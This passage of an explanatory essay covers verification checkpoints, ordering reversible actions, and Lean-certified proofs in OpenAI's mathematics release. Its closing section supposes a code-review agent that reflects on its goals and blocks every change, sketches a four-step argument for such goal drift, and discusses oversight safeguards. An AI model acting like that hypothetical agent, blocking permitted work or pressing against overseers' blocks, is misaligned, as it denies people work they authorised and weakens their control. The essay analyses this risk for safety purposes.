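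The agent can also check every *k* steps and go back to the last accepted point if the check fails. An attempt at a segment costs *k* steps plus the price *c* of a check, and passes with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ, so the expected total cost is

(*n*/*k*) × (*k* + *c*) / (1 − ε)ᵏ

Longer segments need fewer checks, but each error wastes more work. For small ε and cheap checks, the best interval is roughly √(*c*/ε).

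Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-6 Astra on 16-step chains of arithmetic with very large numbers. The model got 4.9% of steps wrong, and a check took about 0.87 times as much work as a step. Without checks, the model completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. With a check every four steps, the interval they had chosen in advance, it failed on 1 of 100 new chains, but each chain took as much work as about 25 steps instead of 16. The check relied on software that combined several steps into one formula, and few real tasks allow that.

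A more ordinary test linked 16 mathematics problems so that each needed an earlier answer. GPT-6 Astra got the final answer right in 65 of 70 chains when it solved the whole chain in one call, and in all 70 when it worked step by step with a model checking each result. The five-chain difference is near the limit of what chance could explain, and some of it may come from working in steps rather than from the checks.

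The checks needn't slow the agent down. *interwhen* (Bhat, Chanda and colleagues, 2026) describes software that copies a model's unfinished trace every few paragraphs and uses the copy to have the model state its progress, such as the moves made so far in a maze, in a fixed format. A separate program checks that statement while the original reasoning continues. If it finds an error, the software discards everything after the copied point, inserts an explanation of the error and lets the model resume. After five failed corrections, the software returns "No solution".

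On mazes, logic puzzles, arithmetic and programming, this raised accuracy by up to 15 percentage points while using less than 1.5 times as many tokens. It was most useful where a program could check something other than the final answer. In a maze, for example, a program can detect a step through a wall long before anyone could check the number of turns. The result depends on the quality of the check, though. For programming, the software checked only that the code compiled, so code that did the wrong thing could still pass.

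Both methods work only when the agent can undo a step, which is possible for a paragraph of reasoning but not for a sent email. Because Bhat and colleagues' checks run alongside the reasoning, an agent could send the email before a check finishes. An agent therefore needs a check that finishes before each action it can't undo, whatever checking interval is most efficient for the rest of the work.

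### Putting reversible actions first

The order of the work matters as well. Suppose an agent has ten steps to do, one of them a purchase without refunds, and each step has a 3% chance of revealing that the purchase is wrong. If the agent buys at step 3, the chance that one of the seven later steps reveals the mistake too late is

1 − 0.97⁷ ≈ 19%

If it buys last, it has already seen all of that evidence. OpenAI's advice to finish the reversible work before asking for approval has the same benefit, and the person approving sees a concrete result.

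For the login change, the agent could write the code, run the tests on a copy of the system and draft the announcement before anyone decides whether to release it. The team could then release the change to 1% of users first.

Sometimes the agent can make an action easier to reverse. It can archive a file instead of deleting it, schedule a message for an hour later or pay extra for a refundable ticket. In the opening example, reducing the loss a mistake causes from 200 units to 30 makes acting now the better choice under the formula. Paying extra is worthwhile if the extra price is less than the loss it prevents.

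Some irreversible steps can't come last, because the agent needs what they produce. If the agent must buy a dataset before analysing it, the team should run its checks before the purchase or try a free sample first.

### How an outside check ends the waiting

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or progress on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper and a construction that two others depended on. These withdrawals reflect only what was found within a day, so three in 722 is not an error rate. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the Cornell mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he suspected there were more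 errors to find.

More reasoning might have caught the sign error and would have taken little compute. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking. But a second run might have repeated the mistake, and a reader would still have had only the model's own output to rely on.

Many of the manuscripts came with something better: code in Lean, a programming language in which software can check every step of a proof. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning the language, puts the share of papers with some Lean code at about 45%. None of the three withdrawn papers included any Lean code.

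Once Lean has accepted a complete proof, any later change in the model's answer is irrelevant. In the threshold formula, *q* − *p* is zero for the formal statement, so even a small downside to waiting outweighs the benefit. An accepted proof is a much stronger reason to stop than an answer that has held steady for an hour.

Someone still has to check that the formal statement is the intended one. Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor explain in *A Beginner’s Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean* that a certificate shows that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but a reader still has to work out what the statement means. A two-line example from Xena looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for positive whole numbers when *n* is at least 3. The formal version is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. People would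 notice that mistake because nobody could prove the statement, but a mistake that made the theorem too easy would be more dangerous because the proof would pass.

Xena counted about 38 papers, out of 290 theorems with Lean code, whose October code never states the main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a 1960 problem in algebra, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise, and seems to have published whatever formal work was ready. Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that 42% of the results had a complete certificate, but that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, Xena reported that many papers still needed this check, though it gave no reason to expect them to fail.

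How long this takes depends on the statement. One of the manuscripts proves that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses the function's definition from Lean's standard library, so an expert can read it quickly. The company Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups needs about 5,600 lines of new definitions to state its theorem, and the Xena post's writer had not met anyone who had carefully checked all of them.

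The reader also needs to run the code. When Anthropic produced 13 million lines of Lean proving Fermat's Last Theorem, the same writer's computer ran out of memory trying to compile it, and the writer would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic lent them a machine with 96 processor cores.

A proof about the login change would settle only the specific claim proved. If the team proves that the code rejects every expired token, the model's uncertainty about expired tokens no longer matters, but its uncertainty about password resets still does.

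### When reflection changes the goal

Longer reasoning might change the agent's goal as well as its answers. Suppose the team tells its code reviewer to keep the login system secure and to release changes promptly, and lets it release them without approval. It behaves well for weeks, but partway through a long backlog it considers what the reviews are for, decides that security matters more than anything else, and blocks every change. Its earlier good behaviour was a kind of intermediate answer about what it should do.

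The argument that this could happen in capable agents has four steps:

1. Long tasks require an agent to notice when a subgoal no longer serves the larger goal, and to drop it.
2. Training on many kinds of task makes this a general habit.
3. A general habit of asking what a goal is for can extend to the instructions themselves.
4. An agent that behaves well only because it has never asked that question may behave differently once it does.

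The fourth step depends on how developers instil goals. They reward a model for being helpful, honest and harmless in particular situations, but this training doesn't settle how to rank those aims when they conflict. An agent can reason about imaginary cases far outside its training, such as what its aims would imply if it ran the whole company. Short tests would not show what it concludes about those cases.

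All four steps have to hold. If each were 80% likely given the ones before it, the conclusion would be only about 41% likely. (The 80% is invented, and nobody has good figures.)

One reply is that people usually keep their values when they reflect on them, and a kind person who thinks hard about ethics seldom becomes cruel. But people also keep the emotions that made them kind, and it's unclear whether a model has anything with the same effect. An agent trained to be good might also endorse its training after reflecting on it. Reflection could even make good goals harder to change, though it would do the same for bad ones.

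Another reply is that competent people often go years without questioning their main purpose, so useful agents might not need to either. The best answer is that people reconsider when they fail, and most life plans don't fail outright. An agent doing difficult research will fail often, so it will have more occasions to question its task. An overseer will then have more attempts to change the task to catch, but can still catch them unless the agent tries harder each time someone blocks it. Developers could also train agents to reconsider small steps readily and large goals rarely, and restart agents that get stuck.

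Reflection can also improve goals. A reviewer that has learned to please the programmers whose code it checks might conclude that this defeats the purpose of reviewing. Goal changes, like flips, can be corrective or harmful, but nobody has an answer key for counting how many are of each kind. The evidence on how longer reasoning affects models' stated attitudes to being switched off is limited and mixed, and a model's questionnaire answers may not match its behaviour at work.

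The threshold still helps if the team treats granting permission as the action it is deciding on. Letting the agent release changes for a year without review is a much larger commitment than letting it release one change. The team can keep the longer permission reversible by setting it to expire and by keeping the means to revoke it outside the agent's control. If the agent keeps notes between sessions, a conclusion it reaches about its goals in one session can carry over to the next, so the team should save earlier copies of the notes and be able to restore them.

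Tests should also match the intended use. An agent that will work for forty hours needs testing after forty hours of work, with its notes in place, on cases where its instructions conflict. Outside checks remain valuable because they don't depend on the agent's motives. For example, a proof that Lean accepts is valid whatever the agent was trying to achieve. But checking the proof doesn't cover the other files the agent edited, so the team has to limit and log those edits separately.
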